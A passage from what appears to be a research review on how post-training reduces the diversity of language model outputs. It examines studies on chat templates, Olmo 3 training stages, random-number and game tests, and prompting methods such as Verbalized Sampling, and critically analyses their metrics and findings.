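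This may explain why the gap was largest for random strings, where the ratio between base and post-trained models reached 10, according to Yang. A base model has little basis for interpreting random tokens, but the template marks the same tokens as a user's message, and a post-trained model may well respond with a standard request for clarification. In that case the template would determine the interpretation almost by itself.

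Interpretation does not explain all of the template's effect, however. *What LLMs Think When You Don't Tell Them What to Think About?* (2026) compares 50 responses from each of fourteen models to the request "Write a metaphor about time". With templates, most of the responses described time as a river or a weaver. Without them, the models also compared time to a mirror, an architect, a currency and a shadow. These are all metaphors about time, so in these examples the template reduced the range of answers to a clear request.

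Giving both kinds of model the template doesn't always solve the problem. In *Steering grids for sparse-autoencoder features* (2026), a Qwen3 base model with 1.7 billion parameters wrote gibberish when prompted in the chat format. The researchers instead gave it plain prompts that began with an instruction to answer the question, and they acknowledge that their comparison mixes the effects of post-training and the template. A base model that had seen the chat markers during midtraining might handle the template better, but its interpretations would already reflect some of the training under study.

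Removing the template from the post-trained model is easier. *As a Language Model* (2026) does this to separate the effects of weights and format on how models refer to themselves, and the same design would also work for the branching factor. Any difference between the base and post-trained models on the same plain prompts would come from the weights. The further fall in branching factor when the post-trained model gets its template would come from the format. As with Yun and colleagues' scores, researchers would also need to check how many of the samples without the template still answer the question.

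## Studies that sort the lost outputs into off-task, wrong and useful

When post-training makes a base model's outputs more alike, the lost outputs are of three kinds. In *off-task* outputs, the model takes the prompt as the start of a quiz or a thread and never answers. *Wrong* outputs are failed attempts to answer, and the rest are *useful* answers that the post-trained model no longer gives. In the mixture formula, off-task outputs come from the choice of interpretation, P(z|x), while wrong and useful answers are part of the variety within one interpretation, P(y|z,x).

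Users lose little when off-task or wrong outputs disappear, but the two losses support different claims. If a model stops turning "What is 7 × 8?" into a worksheet, it has settled on an interpretation, which is evidence that post-training removes interpretations. If it stops answering 54, it has become better at arithmetic but still interprets the question as it did before.

Three studies do part of this sorting. Lake, Choi and Durrett (2024), in *From Distributional to Overton Pluralism*, used 434 short questions on controversial topics, such as whether there were dinosaurs on Noah's Ark, and 50 open-ended questions from the LIMA dataset, such as who was the greatest woman in history. They drew five responses per question from the 7-billion-parameter Llama 2 base model, the same model with the URIAL prompt, and Meta's chat version. GPT-4 then rated the responses. Liu (2026), in *The Alignment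 Tax*, counted how many different responses the base and post-trained versions of Qwen3-14B gave to 200 questions from TruthfulQA, a set of questions that people often answer with a misconception. Karouzos and colleagues could check answers automatically on six of their fifteen Olmo 3 tasks, so they could compare the variety among all outputs with the variety among correct ones.

### How many base outputs were off-task

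Lake's group gave the base model each question under the heading "Query", followed by the heading "Answer". Like the "Q:" and "A:" labels that got GPT-3 to answer, these headings rule out most other interpretations before the model writes anything. A few outputs were still off-task. One of the five base-model samples that the researchers print as examples is a block of JSON data.

Their labels for the controversial questions come closest to a count. GPT-4 sorted each response into "yes", "no", "both" (gave both sides) or "other" (off-topic or didn't answer). Most of the base model's responses were "yes" or "no", so it usually answered the question. The experiment is therefore better evidence of what happens to the answers once the interpretation is mostly settled, and gives little evidence of how much interpretations of a bare question would vary.

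The prompt layout is less clear for the other two studies. In describing their method, Karouzos and colleagues give the number of samples, the temperature and the maximum length, but not the text that surrounded each question for the base model. Liu does not describe the layout in the account of the Qwen3 experiment either.

Olmo 3's base model got 56% right at the first attempt on GSM8K, a set of school maths problems, so it must usually have taken the problem as one to solve. On HumanEval, which asks for a short Python function and runs tests on it, the base model passed only 1.6% of the time. A version trained directly from the base model with reinforcement learning on code passed 66.5% of the time. Yet on MBPP, another set of programming problems, the same training raised the pass rate only from 23.9% to 25.4%. This difference suggests that the base model could already write such functions,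 but wrote its HumanEval answers in a form that the test software could not run. If so, many of the outputs counted as wrong on HumanEval were off-task or badly formatted. HumanEval also overlaps with the post-training data, which may explain part of the gain.

IFEval has the opposite problem, because a continuation that ignores the request can pass some of its automatic checks, on requirements such as length or layout, by accident. For example, a list of further questions meets a ban on commas if none of the questions happens to contain one. The base model passed about 45% of the time, and some of those passes may have been off-task.

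### Separating wrong outputs from narrower right ones

Karouzos and colleagues calculated embedding distance twice for each problem. D_a is the average distance between all 16 outputs, and D_c is the average distance between the correct ones, for problems with at least two. If post-training only removed mistakes, D_a would fall and D_c would stay where it was. The share of the narrowing that remains among correct outputs is therefore

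share = (D_c,base − D_c,post) / (D_a,base − D_a,post).

On GSM8K, for example, D_a fell by 0.094, from 0.172 in the base model to 0.078 in the finished Instruct model. D_c fell by 0.061, from 0.135 to 0.074. So about 65% of the narrowing remains when the wrong answers are left out. The table gives the same calculation for all six tasks, next to the shares the researchers report.

| Task | All outputs, base → Instruct | Correct outputs, base → Instruct | Share remaining, from these scores | Share remaining, as reported |
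|---|---|---|---|---|
| IFEval | 0.349 → 0.154 | 0.333 → 0.155 | 91% | 83.4% |
| MATH, algebra | 0.146 → 0.057 | 0.119 → 0.057 | 70% | 57–64% |
| GSM8K | 0.172 → 0.078 | 0.135 → 0.074 | 65% | 57–64% |
| MBPP | 0.291 → 0.069 | 0.196 → 0.058 | 62% | 38% |
| MATH, geometry | 0.198 → 0.101 | 0.145 → 0.087 | 60% | 57–64% |
| HumanEval | 0.411 → 0.093 | 0.123 → 0.091 | 10% | under 10% |

The last two columns should agree, but they differ widely on MBPP. The reasoning version of the model doesn't close the gap, since its scores give 65% on MBPP and 95% on IFEval. The two MBPP figures, 62% and 38%, add up to exactly 100%, so the reported one may be the share of narrowing that came from removing wrong programs. That mix-up would not explain the difference on IFEval, though. Either way, nearly all the narrowing on IFEval remains among outputs that pass, while hardly any does on HumanEval.

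The HumanEval figure is the weakest of the six. The base model solved only 14% of the problems even once in 16 attempts, so at most 23 of the 164 problems can count towards its D_c, and these are presumably the easiest ones. The post-trained D_c covers nearly the whole set. Comparing the two mixes a change in the model with a change in the problems. (The researchers' breakdown by correctness gives the base model an accuracy of 18% on HumanEval, which does not fit with a 14% chance of solving a problem at all.)

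On the maths tasks, the correct outputs lost some variety, but they had little to begin with. All correct solutions to a GSM8K problem end in the same number, so D_c there measures differences in method and wording. The base model's correct answers to a problem amounted to about 1.7 effective answers by the Vendi score, compared with 1.3 to 1.6 for post-trained models.

Karouzos and colleagues call the narrowing among correct outputs genuine and the rest quality control. In terms of the mixture formula, quality control covers the loss of both off-task outputs and failed answers, while the narrowing among correct outputs is a loss within the interpretation, apart from any off-task outputs that pass IFEval's checks. The quality-control share is therefore a rough upper limit on how much of the collapse could come from settling on one interpretation. On the maths tasks that limit is around 30%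 to 40%, and the true figure is probably much lower, since the base model's wrong answers must include many failed attempts at the problem.

### Wrong answers that were worth having

Removing wrong outputs makes repeated sampling less useful. Christiano mentioned one use of repeated sampling, which is to choose an answer by a vote across many attempts. This works when the wrong answers differ from one another and the right ones agree. With 16 samples per problem, voting raised the base model's accuracy on GSM8K from 56% to 80.4%, but raised the finished reasoning model's only from 93% to 93.4%, because its samples were nearly all the same.

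A single attempt by the reasoning model is still better than a vote over 16 by the base model, so voting does not justify keeping the base model's variety here. Two models of about equal accuracy allow a closer comparison. On algebra problems, a version trained only with reinforcement learning on maths got about 49% right at the first attempt, and so did the reasoning model when the researchers stopped it from writing out its steps. Voting added 15 points for the version trained only with reinforcement learning and 7 for the reasoning model. The former also had about twice the embedding distance among its correct answers.

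Voting hurt every model on TruthfulQA, where the most common answer was often the misconception the question was designed to bring out. There, variety would help only if a user could recognise the right answer among the samples.

Liu considers a similar use, catching a model's mistakes. Some methods sample several answers to one question and treat disagreement between them as a warning. If all the samples have the same content, these methods can't separate right answers from wrong ones. Liu measured this with a score on which guessing gets 0.5 and perfect detection gets 1. On the questions where Qwen3's ten samples formed a single group, the sampling methods necessarily scored exactly 0.5. A measure based on the model's token probabilities scored 0.603, so the probabilities still contained a little information about the model's uncertainty that the samples did not.

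### Two assistants with different amounts of variety

Comparing the three training routes in Olmo 3 is another way to separate interpretation from variety among answers. The Think route produces the reasoning model, the Instruct route produces the ordinary assistant, and RL-Zero applies reinforcement learning directly to the base model. Karouzos and colleagues report that, averaged over the 15 tasks, 38% of the base model's embedding distance remained at the end of the Think route, 34% at the end of Instruct and 93% at the end of RL-Zero.

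Nearly all of Think's loss came in supervised fine-tuning. After that stage, 38% of the variety remained. DPO then removed about four points, and reinforcement learning restored them. Instruct had 62% left after fine-tuning, and DPO removed another 23 points. Both fine-tuning datasets had more than two million examples, but the Think data came from two models that write out their reasoning, while the Instruct data came from a wider range of models. Instruct's fine-tuning started from the fine-tuned Think model and recovered a median of 40% of the variety that Think had lost.

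After two million examples of requests with responses, the Think and Instruct models surely both treat a question as a request, and they follow instructions about equally well (78.0% for Think and 78.7% for Instruct on IFEval). On TruthfulQA, however, the fine-tuned Instruct model had an embedding distance of 0.327, close to the base model's 0.353, while the fine-tuned Think model had 0.119. Settling on an interpretation cannot explain this gap, because both models settled on the same one, so the gap must come from what the training examples contained.

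Some of Instruct's extra variety may just have been poor output. This fits the summarisation results, where a GPT model preferred the fine-tuned Instruct model's summaries of CNN articles to the reference summaries only 20% of the time, compared with 97% for Think's. It fits the TruthfulQA results less well, because the two models' accuracy there differed by less than half a point.

Some of the variety behind RL-Zero's 93% may be off-task outputs and failed answers that an assistant ought to lose, because the RL-Zero models also kept much of the base model's behaviour. They solved 50% to 61% of GSM8K problems on the first attempt, and a GPT model rated their stories about as good as the base model's.

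The researchers also tested whether writing out the steps first narrowed the reasoning model's final answers. They inserted an empty reasoning section so that the model answered straight away. Accuracy on GSM8K dropped by 18 points. Variety did not recover on most tasks, though it rose slightly for stories, from 0.20 to 0.25. The narrowing seems to come from the weights rather than the reasoning format.

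### Whether the missing answers were useful

Embedding distance shows that answers have become more alike, but not whether any of the lost answers contained something a user would want. Lake and colleagues tried to measure this directly by pairing each chat response with five base-model responses to the same question, then assessing how much of each base response the chat response covered and how helpful the base response was.

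They measured coverage in two ways. The lexical measure counts the word stems that the responses share and divides by the number that appear in either:

coverage = |base ∩ chat| / |base ∪ chat|.

For the semantic measure, GPT-4 scored the base response from 1, if it contained completely new information, to 5, if the chat response made it redundant. GPT-4 also rated the base response's helpfulness from 1 to 5.

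If post-training suppressed good material, some helpful base responses would have low coverage, meaning that little of their content appeared in the chat response. On the 50 open-ended questions, the researchers found that base responses with low coverage tended to be unhelpful, and that helpful ones contained mostly the same information as the chat response. They conclude that the chat model does not lose much high-quality information.

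The lexical measure is a poor guide to missing information because it depends on length. Responses to the open-ended questions averaged 149 words from the base model and 552 from the chat model. If a base response has 40 distinct word stems and the chat response has 200, including those 40, coverage is only 0.2, although the base response adds nothing. The semantic measure avoids this problem, but it relies on GPT-4's ratings of helpfulness, which may be low for a short, blunt answer even when it makes a good point.

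The researchers drew only five samples per question, at a temperature of 0.5, which makes unlikely tokens rarer, so an unusual suggestion would seldom appear. In the jumper example, the advice to dye the wool dark red came up once in sixteen samples at the normal temperature, so five samples at 0.5 would probably miss it. The result is good evidence that the chat model keeps the base model's common helpful content, but weak evidence about whether it keeps the rare kind.

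Lake and colleagues state several limits. They tested models of up to 7 billion parameters on two sets of English questions, and they consider word overlap and GPT-4's ratings imperfect measures of meaning. They also warn that views missing from the base model would not be counted as lost, which is a problem for cultures that the training text represents poorly.

### Many answers in one response

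The chat model's long responses explain much of this result. On the controversial questions, base responses averaged 37 words and usually took one side, while the chat model's averaged 412 words and usually presented both. The chat model was also much more consistent from sample to sample.

Lake's group describe the change with two terms from a 2024 framework by Sorensen and colleagues. A model has *distributional pluralism* if different samples express different views. It has *Overton pluralism* if a single response sets out the range of views. The name refers to the Overton window, the range of opinions that people consider acceptable in public debate. On their account, post-training reduces distributional pluralism and increases Overton pluralism.

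A variety score measures only how much variety has fallen. If a base model answers "yes" in three samples and "no" in two, the entropy of its answers is 0.97 bits. If a chat model gives both sides in all five, the entropy is 0, although each reader learns more. Similarly, the jumper example could include a Model C that always lists the same four ways to remove wine. By total entropy, Model C has collapsed further than Model B, which had only 1.5 effective outputs and did lose methods, but Model C's user sees all four methods in the first reply.

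Overton pluralism also has drawbacks. A reply that lists two sides can make them look equally good when they aren't, as with some of the controversial questions, such as the one about Noah's Ark. If a base model says "yes" four times in five, its samples roughly show how strongly the training text leans that way, and a reply with both sides may leave this out. Merging the answers is an improvement only if the single reply states the proportions, which resembles Christiano's point about a model that should say "Probably".

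Answers to some requests can't be merged into one reply. A reply can list four cleaning methods, but a person who asks for a bedtime story wants one story. The two question sets in this study consist mostly of requests for information and advice, which suit a merged reply. The researchers removed questions about coding, summarising and rewriting documents because these have narrow solutions or different standards of quality.

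### Imitating the chat model

Lake and colleagues also asked the reverse question, whether the chat model produces anything that the base model could not. They tried to make the base model imitate the chat model's responses through prompts alone. The strongest prompt contained three example questions, each followed by a summary of the chat model's response and then the response itself. It ended with the new question and a summary of the chat model's response to it.

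They drew five responses from the base model with this prompt and took the one most similar to a chat model's response, measured by the share of word stems in common. By this measure, the base model's best responses were about as close to a chat response as two chat responses to the same question were to each other. The average similarities were 0.33 and 0.34 on the open-ended questions, and 0.31 and 0.36 on the controversial ones.

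The test favors the base model because it compares the best of five samples with an average. On the controversial questions, the imitation's average was 0.25 rather than 0.31. The summary also gives the base model the content of the answer, so the similarity comes partly from copying. Without the summary, the URIAL prompt reached 0.24 at best, and the bare "Query" and "Answer" headings 0.11. The experiment shows that the chat model's answers are within the base model's range, which agrees with the finding that post-training only reweights existing outputs. It doesn't show how likely the base model was to give those answers.

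### Counting answers by their spelling

Liu makes the strongest claim that the lost variety is valuable. In ten samples per question, the base version of Qwen3-14B gave an average of 9.26 different responses and the post-trained version gave 3.58. All ten samples fell into one group on 28.5% of questions for the post-trained model and 1% for the base model. Liu says the base responses were factually meaningful and reflected real diversity in what the model knows, but bases this on reading some of them and does not report how many were true, false or off-task.

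The figure of 9.26 can't support the claim, because Liu uses spelling, not meaning, to decide whether two responses are different. The method lists every pair of neighbouring characters in each response and puts two responses in the same group if they share at least 40% of their combined pairs. If A matches B and B matches C, all three go in the same group.

In a made-up example, "watermelon seeds are harmful" and "watermelon seeds are harmless" share 76% of their character pairs, so they would count as the same response. "They simply pass through your body" shares only 6% with "watermelon seeds are harmless", so those two would count as different, although they agree. In the jumper example, ten samples that recommended four methods in ten different wordings could easily score close to 10. The base model's score is already near the maximum, so it doesn't show whether the samples gave four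 different answers or ten.

Response length also affects the number of groups. Liu stopped each response at 40 tokens, or about 27 words, which is often just the opening of an answer. When Liu let the post-trained model write more on a sample of 50 questions, the average number of groups rose from 3.02 at 40 tokens to 7.46 at 100 and 8.30 at 200. Longer answers close most of the gap between the two models. One likely reason is that assistants often begin by restating the question, which makes their first 27 words more alike than the rest.

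When Liu used embeddings to group answers by meaning, they looked more uniform than when grouped by spelling. The post-trained model's answers formed a single group on 40% of the 790 TruthfulQA questions by spelling and on 79% by meaning. But Liu compared base and post-trained models only by spelling, so there is no figure for how many different meanings the base model's answers had. The two methods can also give very different results for the same model. Mistral-7B-Instruct's answers formed a single group on 1% of 200 questions by spelling, and on 78% or 92% of 50 questions by meaning, depending on the embedding model. The two embedding models' group counts for each question had a correlation of only 0.033. Liu takes this as independent confirmation, but it gives no reason to trust either embedding model on any particular question.

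Results from other models raise further doubts about how general the result is. For a Mistral model, supervised fine-tuning lowered the average from 9.28 groups to 8.63, and DPO lowered it to 8.01. For Tülu 3, the base model scored 9.46 and the finished assistant 9.31, a difference too small to distinguish from chance. Liu attributes the contrast with Qwen3 to different training recipes, which may be right. But the method could also miss a real loss of variety in meaning in Tülu 3, since Karouzos and colleagues found that Olmo 3's wording often became more varied while its answers converged.

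### Where the three studies agree and clash

All three studies find that samples become more alike after post-training, but they disagree about whether this matters. Lake and colleagues attribute the change mostly to quality control and merging, while Liu interprets it as a loss of real knowledge. Karouzos and colleagues, who cite Lake's group as an example of the quality-control view, argue that both sides are partly right and that how much each explains depends on the task.

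The studies disagree partly because they measure different things. Lake's coverage measure checks whether a piece of information survives somewhere in a long reply, while embedding distance measures how much the replies differ from one another. Model C, with its unchanging list of four methods, would score well on the first and badly on the second, and both results would be correct. This seems most likely to happen on the controversial questions, and it may also happen on TruthfulQA. Olmo 3's embedding distance on TruthfulQA fell from 0.353 for the base model to 0.075 for the reasoning model and 0.115 for the ordinary assistant. Nobody has checked whether those similar answers cover more ground than the base model's varied ones.

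The conflict is harder to explain away for stories and for instructions with checkable requirements. On story prompts, a GPT model preferred the finished Olmo 3 models to the base model 97% of the time, so the stories did improve. But the effective number of different stories, measured by the Vendi score, fell from 6.9 to 2.6. The finished models can't have kept the rest by merging them, because each response is a single story. On IFEval, which tests instructions with checkable requirements, most of the loss of variety remained among responses that passed, so removing wrong outputs can't explain most of it.

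Value-laden questions fall between these cases. On PRISM, a set of conversations about values with people from many countries, the reasoning model's embedding distance was 78% lower than the base model's. Karouzos and colleagues could not split this loss because there is no correct answer to check. A classifier that looks for contradictions between samples gave the reasoning model a score of 1.04 and the ordinary assistant 0.95, where a score above 1 means that the samples contradict each other more than they agree. The researchers can't say whether the reasoning model's contradictions are different opinions or inconsistency, and they note that their measures don't show which perspectives are lost. Applying Lake's four labels to these answers would show whether the assistant had dropped one side or had started to give both every time.

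The results on the controversial questions fit the claim that little of value is lost, but not the reason usually given for it. With the "Query" and "Answer" headings, the base model's responses were mostly answers, and they differed because some said yes and others said no. Post-training replaced these with replies that gave both sides, so the variety lost was among answers to one interpretation of the question.

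## Tests where the request is clear and variety still shrinks

The clearest test of the interpretation account uses a request that both kinds of model already carry out. P(z|x) in the mixture formula is then close to 1 for the same interpretation in both models, so any gap in variety must come from P(y|z,x).

Requests for a random number suit these tests unusually well. There are few valid outputs, a program can recognise them, and asking for a random number implies that the answer should vary.

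### The number 97

In *Mysteries of mode collapse*, janus used a prompt that left a base model almost nothing to interpret. The prompt had a request for a random integer between 0 and 100 after "Q:" and the start of a reply, "Ok, the integer is", after "A:", so the next token almost had to be a number. The GPT-3 base model davinci gave the numbers fairly even probabilities, with 42 slightly more likely, while text-davinci-002 strongly favoured 97. Across other prompts, text-davinci-002's most likely number had a probability between roughly 10% and 70% and was usually 97, 33 or 42.

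An even spread isn't clearly the right prediction for that prompt, because the reply could come from a person who says the first number that comes to mind. So janus tried prompts in which the speaker only reports the roll of a fair die, and text-davinci-002 favoured the highest number. Imitation of human habits can't easily explain this, because a person doesn't choose the result of a roll.

When janus instead wrote the request as a Python interpreter session, text-davinci-002 spread its numbers more evenly than davinci did. The same code inside a chat worked much less well. So text-davinci-002, the post-trained model, could still produce a nearly even spread, but mainly when the text looked like a program's output. It seems to have settled on being an assistant, and to give a narrow range of numbers in that role.

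### Which training stage narrows the numbers

At first, janus and many others blamed RLHF, but text-davinci-002 probably never went through it. Suspicion then shifted to supervised fine-tuning. Other researchers gave the same prompt to the next model, text-davinci-003, which OpenAI did train with RLHF, and it showed no preference for 97. These researchers also pointed out that ordinary fine-tuning lacks RLHF's penalty for moving away from the starting model. But the starting model has usually been fine-tuned already, so the penalty can limit further narrowing but can't restore the variety that fine-tuning removed.

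The comparison with davinci is also flawed because both text-davinci models descend from a different base model, code-davinci-002. Some of the difference janus saw may therefore not come from post-training.

Supervised fine-tuning can leave a model with a narrow range of replies. *Diversity in Large Language Models under Supervised Fine-Tuning* (2026) prints ten replies to "Tell me a funny joke" from a model fine-tuned with the standard loss. All ten are jokes, so the model interpreted the request correctly, but four are about a chicken at a séance and three are about scientists who don't trust atoms. The paper includes no base-model jokes for comparison, so these ten don't show how much variety fine-tuning removed.

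*Attributing Mode Collapse in the fine-tuning of Large Language Models* measures the effect of each step in a controlled training pipeline. It reports that supervised and reward-based fine-tuning have different effects on the variety of next-token predictions and of finished outputs.

### Random integers from Llama 3.1

A cleaner test needs several post-trained models with the same base. *Base Models Beat Aligned Models at Randomness and Creativity* (West and Potts, 2025) compares the Llama 3.1 base model, at 8 billion and 70 billion parameters, with Meta's own post-trained version and three versions from the Tülu 3 recipe. The Tülu 3 versions are taken after supervised fine-tuning (SFT), after DPO, and after the full recipe, which adds reinforcement learning.

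The basic request was "Generate a random integer, uniformly between 0 and 10 (inclusive)." Post-trained models received this request in their own chat templates. The base model received it as plain text, sometimes with slightly different wording, because base models often need a request that reads as context rather than as a command. West and Potts discarded every output that didn't follow the task and kept sampling until they had 1,500 valid integers from each model. They report discarding only a small share from any model.

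That detail means the base model nearly always produced a number and the filter removed the exceptions, so any remaining difference lies within one interpretation.

The base model spread its numbers much more evenly. The post-trained models' χ² scores, which rise as the counts move away from equal shares, were roughly ten times the base model's or higher. All the post-trained models favoured 7, and Meta's version gave it most of the time. The base model's most common number was also 7, but by a much smaller margin, so post-training seems to have exaggerated an existing preference. In this test, SFT alone narrowed the numbers, and the versions with further training were narrower still.

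Raising the temperature didn't restore the lost variety. For the 8-billion-parameter models, West and Potts raised each post-trained model's temperature until its next-token entropy was at least as high as the base model's. The numbers it produced were still less evenly distributed than the base model's, because much of the extra probability went to tokens that weren't valid answers. janus had seen much the same with "are bugs real?".

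West and Potts also asked for ten random integers in one reply. All the models' counts became more even, and with 70 billion parameters the three Tülu versions scored between 18.3 and 22.9, more even than the base model's 29.2. With 8 billion, the base model was still far more even, at 13.9 against 52.3 or more. But the post-trained models reached this evenness by avoiding repeats. They most often produced a sequence with no repeated integer, which random sampling would produce about once in 650 sequences. Random sampling and the base model most often produced three repeats.

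### Games and poems

A person can get random numbers from a one-line program, so a bias towards 7 matters little in itself. West and Potts therefore tried two games in which a predictable player loses. In rock-paper-scissors, the model played 500 games of ten rounds against a program that had access to its next-token probabilities. The program added up the probabilities of the tokens for each move and played the move that beats the most likely one. In hide-and-seek, the model chose a hiding place each round and the program searched the most likely one. The table gives the percentage of rounds won minus the percentage lost.

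| Model | Rock-paper-scissors, 8B | Rock-paper-scissors, 70B | Hide-and-seek, 8B | Hide-and-seek, 70B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Perfectly random player | 0.0 | 0.0 | 71.4 | 71.4 |
| Llama 3.1 base | −21.6 | −15.0 | 33.8 | 51.0 |
| Tülu after SFT | −25.4 | −21.3 | −18.2 | 6.2 |
| Tülu after DPO | −34.9 | −34.0 | −50.0 | −30.2 |
| Tülu, full recipe | −40.1 | −33.6 | −55.2 | −33.6 |
| Meta's post-trained version | −36.9 | −50.1 | −13.0 | −38.0 |

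The base model did best in every column, but it was far from random. Its most likely move in rock-paper-scissors typically had a probability near 0.5, compared with a third for an ideal player. In some rounds, Meta's 70-billion-parameter version gave one move a probability close to 1. The post-trained models also became more predictable after a win or a tie than after a loss, as people do.

The game tests are weaker evidence about interpretation than the integer test. The prompt described the game and included an instruction to give the next move, but no instruction to be unpredictable, so a model could reasonably pick the move that seemed best. The adversary also based its estimate on the first token alone, while the move came from the full output. If the base model more often began with something other than a move, the adversary would have predicted its moves less accurately, which could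 have inflated the base model's score.

For poems, West and Potts asked for four lines on an everyday topic and kept only outputs of that length. They print five poems about coffee from each of three 70-billion-parameter models (the base model, Meta's version and the full Tülu recipe), and all fifteen fulfil the request. All five from Meta's version contain the phrase "lifting fog", and three open with the same line about a rich aroma. One of the base model's poems is about brain receptors, and another describes coffee that tempts the drinker to add a drop of poison.

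Human raters compared poems from the same three models on four topics. On every topic, the poem they ranked most original came from the base model, and the one they ranked most pleasant came from a post-trained model. The ranking covers only five poems per model on each topic, and how original the top-ranked poem is doesn't measure how much a model's five poems differ.

### Ten answers to an open request

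Random numbers are an extreme case because the filter for valid outputs is simple. In *Optimizing Diversity and Quality through Base-Aligned Model Collaboration*, Wang, Yang and colleagues (2026) tested Llama-3-8B and its post-trained version on real user requests that have no single right answer, drawing ten outputs per request from each model. They scored the outputs using the method from NoveltyBench, a benchmark of requests with many good answers, such as naming an African capital. A classifier trained on human judgements sorts the ten outputs into groups that would serve the user equally well, and a reward model scores the quality of each output.

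The base model averaged 8.13 groups and the post-trained model 2.58, which makes the base model 3.15 times as diverse. The average quality scores were 1.28 for the base model and 7.62 for the post-trained model. A reward model's scores have no natural zero, so only the differences between them are meaningful, and the 5.95-fold increase that Wang and colleagues report means little. By the usual formula, a gap of 6.34 points means that a person would choose the post-trained response over the base response about 998 times out of 1,000.

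The group count includes outputs that don't carry out the request. Suppose six of the ten base outputs are unrelated continuations, each in its own group, and the other four are answers that fall into two groups. The score is 8, the same as if all ten were answers in eight groups, but the user has only two different answers. Wang and colleagues don't report how many base outputs addressed the request, and the very low quality score suggests that many didn't, or did so badly. The ratio of 3.15 therefore can't show how much variety among answers post-training removed.

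The paper's proposed method, BACo, gives better evidence. It combines the two models during generation. The post-trained model always supplies the first token. After that, in the best version, the post-trained model supplies punctuation and formatting, and the base model chooses words where its own top probability falls below a threshold. This reverses nudging, in which the post-trained model chooses at those points. The output ends only when the post-trained model's most likely next token is the end-of-text token.

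BACo comes close to the comparison that the nudging experiments lacked. The post-trained model determines what kind of text the output is, at least at the start and the end, and the base model writes much of the content. On IFEval and GSM8K, where a program checks the answers, BACo's outputs varied more than the post-trained model's at the same accuracy. Giving the base model more influence therefore increased variety without increasing failures, which fits the narrowing among correct answers in Olmo 3.

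Wang and colleagues also tried the same method with two post-trained models. They scored each pair by the area under its diversity-quality curve, on a scale from 0 to 1. The pair with a base model scored 0.474, compared with 0.014 for the two post-trained models. Switching between two models isn't enough to produce the gain, so the gain probably comes from the base model's wider choice of words and ideas.

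The human ratings in the study are weaker evidence for BACo than they appear. Four annotators judged BACo's content more varied than the post-trained model's on 77.1% of NoveltyBench prompts and 58.4% of user requests. But the researchers had adjusted the settings of both so that their automatic quality scores matched. In one printed example, a woman in Corfu wants an email asking her boyfriend in Munich to visit more often. The post-trained model, sampled at a temperature of 1.45, wrote three emails, two of which turn into gibberish. BACo wrote three complete emails to him. Annotators had instructions to choose the other set whenever one contained too much gibberish to judge, so some of BACo's wins may reflect the post-trained model's high temperature more than BACo's own variety.

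### Asking for several answers at once

The tests so far drew separate replies to the same request. In *Verbalized Sampling*, Zhang, Yu and colleagues (2025) changed the request from one joke about coffee to five jokes with their probabilities. The full instruction tells the model to sample at random either from all possible responses or only from unlikely ones, such as those with a probability below 0.10.

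The idea comes from their explanation of why variety shrinks even when the request is clear. They argue that people who rate responses prefer familiar text, so that the reward for a response contains a bonus for being typical:

r(x, y) = r_true(x, y) + α log π_ref(y|x),

where r_true is the response's real merit, π_ref is the base model's probability for it, and α is the strength of the bias. Putting this into the exact solution for preference training gives

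π(y|x) ∝ π_ref(y|x)^γ · exp(r_true(x, y)/β), with γ = 1 + α/β.

For equally good answers, training then raises each of the base model's probabilities to the power γ and rescales them, as a lower temperature would. With γ = 3, four such answers with probabilities of 40%, 30%, 20% and 10% move to 64%, 27%, 8% and 1%. All four carry out the request, so none of the lost variety comes from losing interpretations.

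To test for the bias, Zhang and colleagues took 6,874 pairs of responses that raters had judged equally correct and estimated α from their helpfulness ratings. The estimate was 0.57 when they measured typicality with one base model and 0.65 with another, so raters tended to find the more typical response more helpful. But typical responses may also have been clearer or better organised, which equal correctness doesn't rule out.

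The formula predicts that if all the answers have equal merit, a post-trained model's most likely answer will also be the base model's. That holds for the number 7 in Llama 3.1. It doesn't hold for 97 in text-davinci-002, since davinci's most likely answer was 42, by a small margin, and janus found no correlation between the probabilities the two models gave each number. But davinci wasn't the direct parent of text-davinci-002, so the older result isn't a fair test.

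Zhang and colleagues reason that a request for one joke gets the most typical joke, whereas a request for a set of jokes with probabilities gets the most typical set, which is varied. In creative writing, asking for a set with probabilities raised diversity to between 1.6 and 2.1 times that of a direct request, and they report that it recovered 66.8% of the base model's diversity. The gain was greater for larger models. Direct requests for the names of US states mostly returned California and Texas. When they asked for a set with probabilities instead, the probabilities that Claude Sonnet 4 wrote down, averaged over ten trials, were close to the frequencies of the states' names in a large body of pretraining text.

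These results support a modified version of the interpretation account. The weights are the same for both requests, so the model can still produce the extra answers. It treats "tell me a joke" as a request for one typical joke and "tell me five jokes with their probabilities" as a request for a range, and does what the user asked both times. In the jumper example, Model B recommends one method 90% of the time but might list all four if someone asked for every way to remove the wine.

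Verbalized Sampling may bring back variety because it asks for more than one answer, not because it asks for probabilities. *No Single Best Model for Diversity* (2026) finds that the method does about as well as a plain instruction to give all the answers, or worse. On a set of simple questions with many answers, GPT-4o reached a coverage score of 89.8% within 50 answers when the prompt just asked for all of them, and 68.6% with the original Verbalized Sampling prompt. For Llama 8B, the scores were 88.6% and 79.2%. Giving several answers is also a simpler task for a model than sampling from a distribution.

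A model can write a varied list and still give little variety across separate samples. When it writes its third joke in a list, the first two are already in the text, so it can avoid repeating them. Separate samples have no such record, so they vary only if the model spreads its probability over many first words. In the integer experiments, the post-trained models spread their numbers fairly evenly when they wrote ten in a row, mostly by avoiding repeats, but they kept choosing 7 when each reply contained a single number. The instruction for single numbers included the word "uniformly", so the user had asked for variety.

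When the possible answers fit in a list, software can work around this by asking the model for the list with probabilities and making the random choice itself, so two people who ask for a US state can get different ones. This is less useful for long outputs, and Zhang and colleagues found that quality drops when a single reply contains too many candidates. *PRISM* (2026) describes how separate samples have to differ in reinforcement learning on mathematics or code, where a model attempts the same problem many times and learns little from the rewards if every attempt repeats one solution. It proposes further training that lets users control the variety between samples, arguing that existing methods rarely let a model produce it on demand.

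## Tests with ambiguous requests, where a model can guess, cover or ask

Requests for a joke or a random integer are clear, but many ordinary questions have more than one meaning. *AmbigQA* (Min, Michael and colleagues, 2020) gives the example of a Google search for when the first Harry Potter film came out. The film premiered in London on 4 November 2001 and reached British and American cinemas on 16 November, so either date could be right.

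Post-training rightly removes any doubt about whether this text is a request. But the date the user wants is still unclear, and only the user can clarify it.

Doubt about what the person is asking for lies inside the term P(y|z,x). Suppose z is the interpretation of the prompt as a request, and let m be a *meaning*, one of the things a person could be asking for in those words. Then

P(y|z,x) = Σ_m P(m|z,x) · P(y|m,z,x).

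If post-training puts nearly all the probability on one interpretation m, the model follows the instruction only when the user meant that m. The user may well have a single interpretation in mind, as the argument for harmless collapse assumes, but the wording of the request doesn't always show which one.

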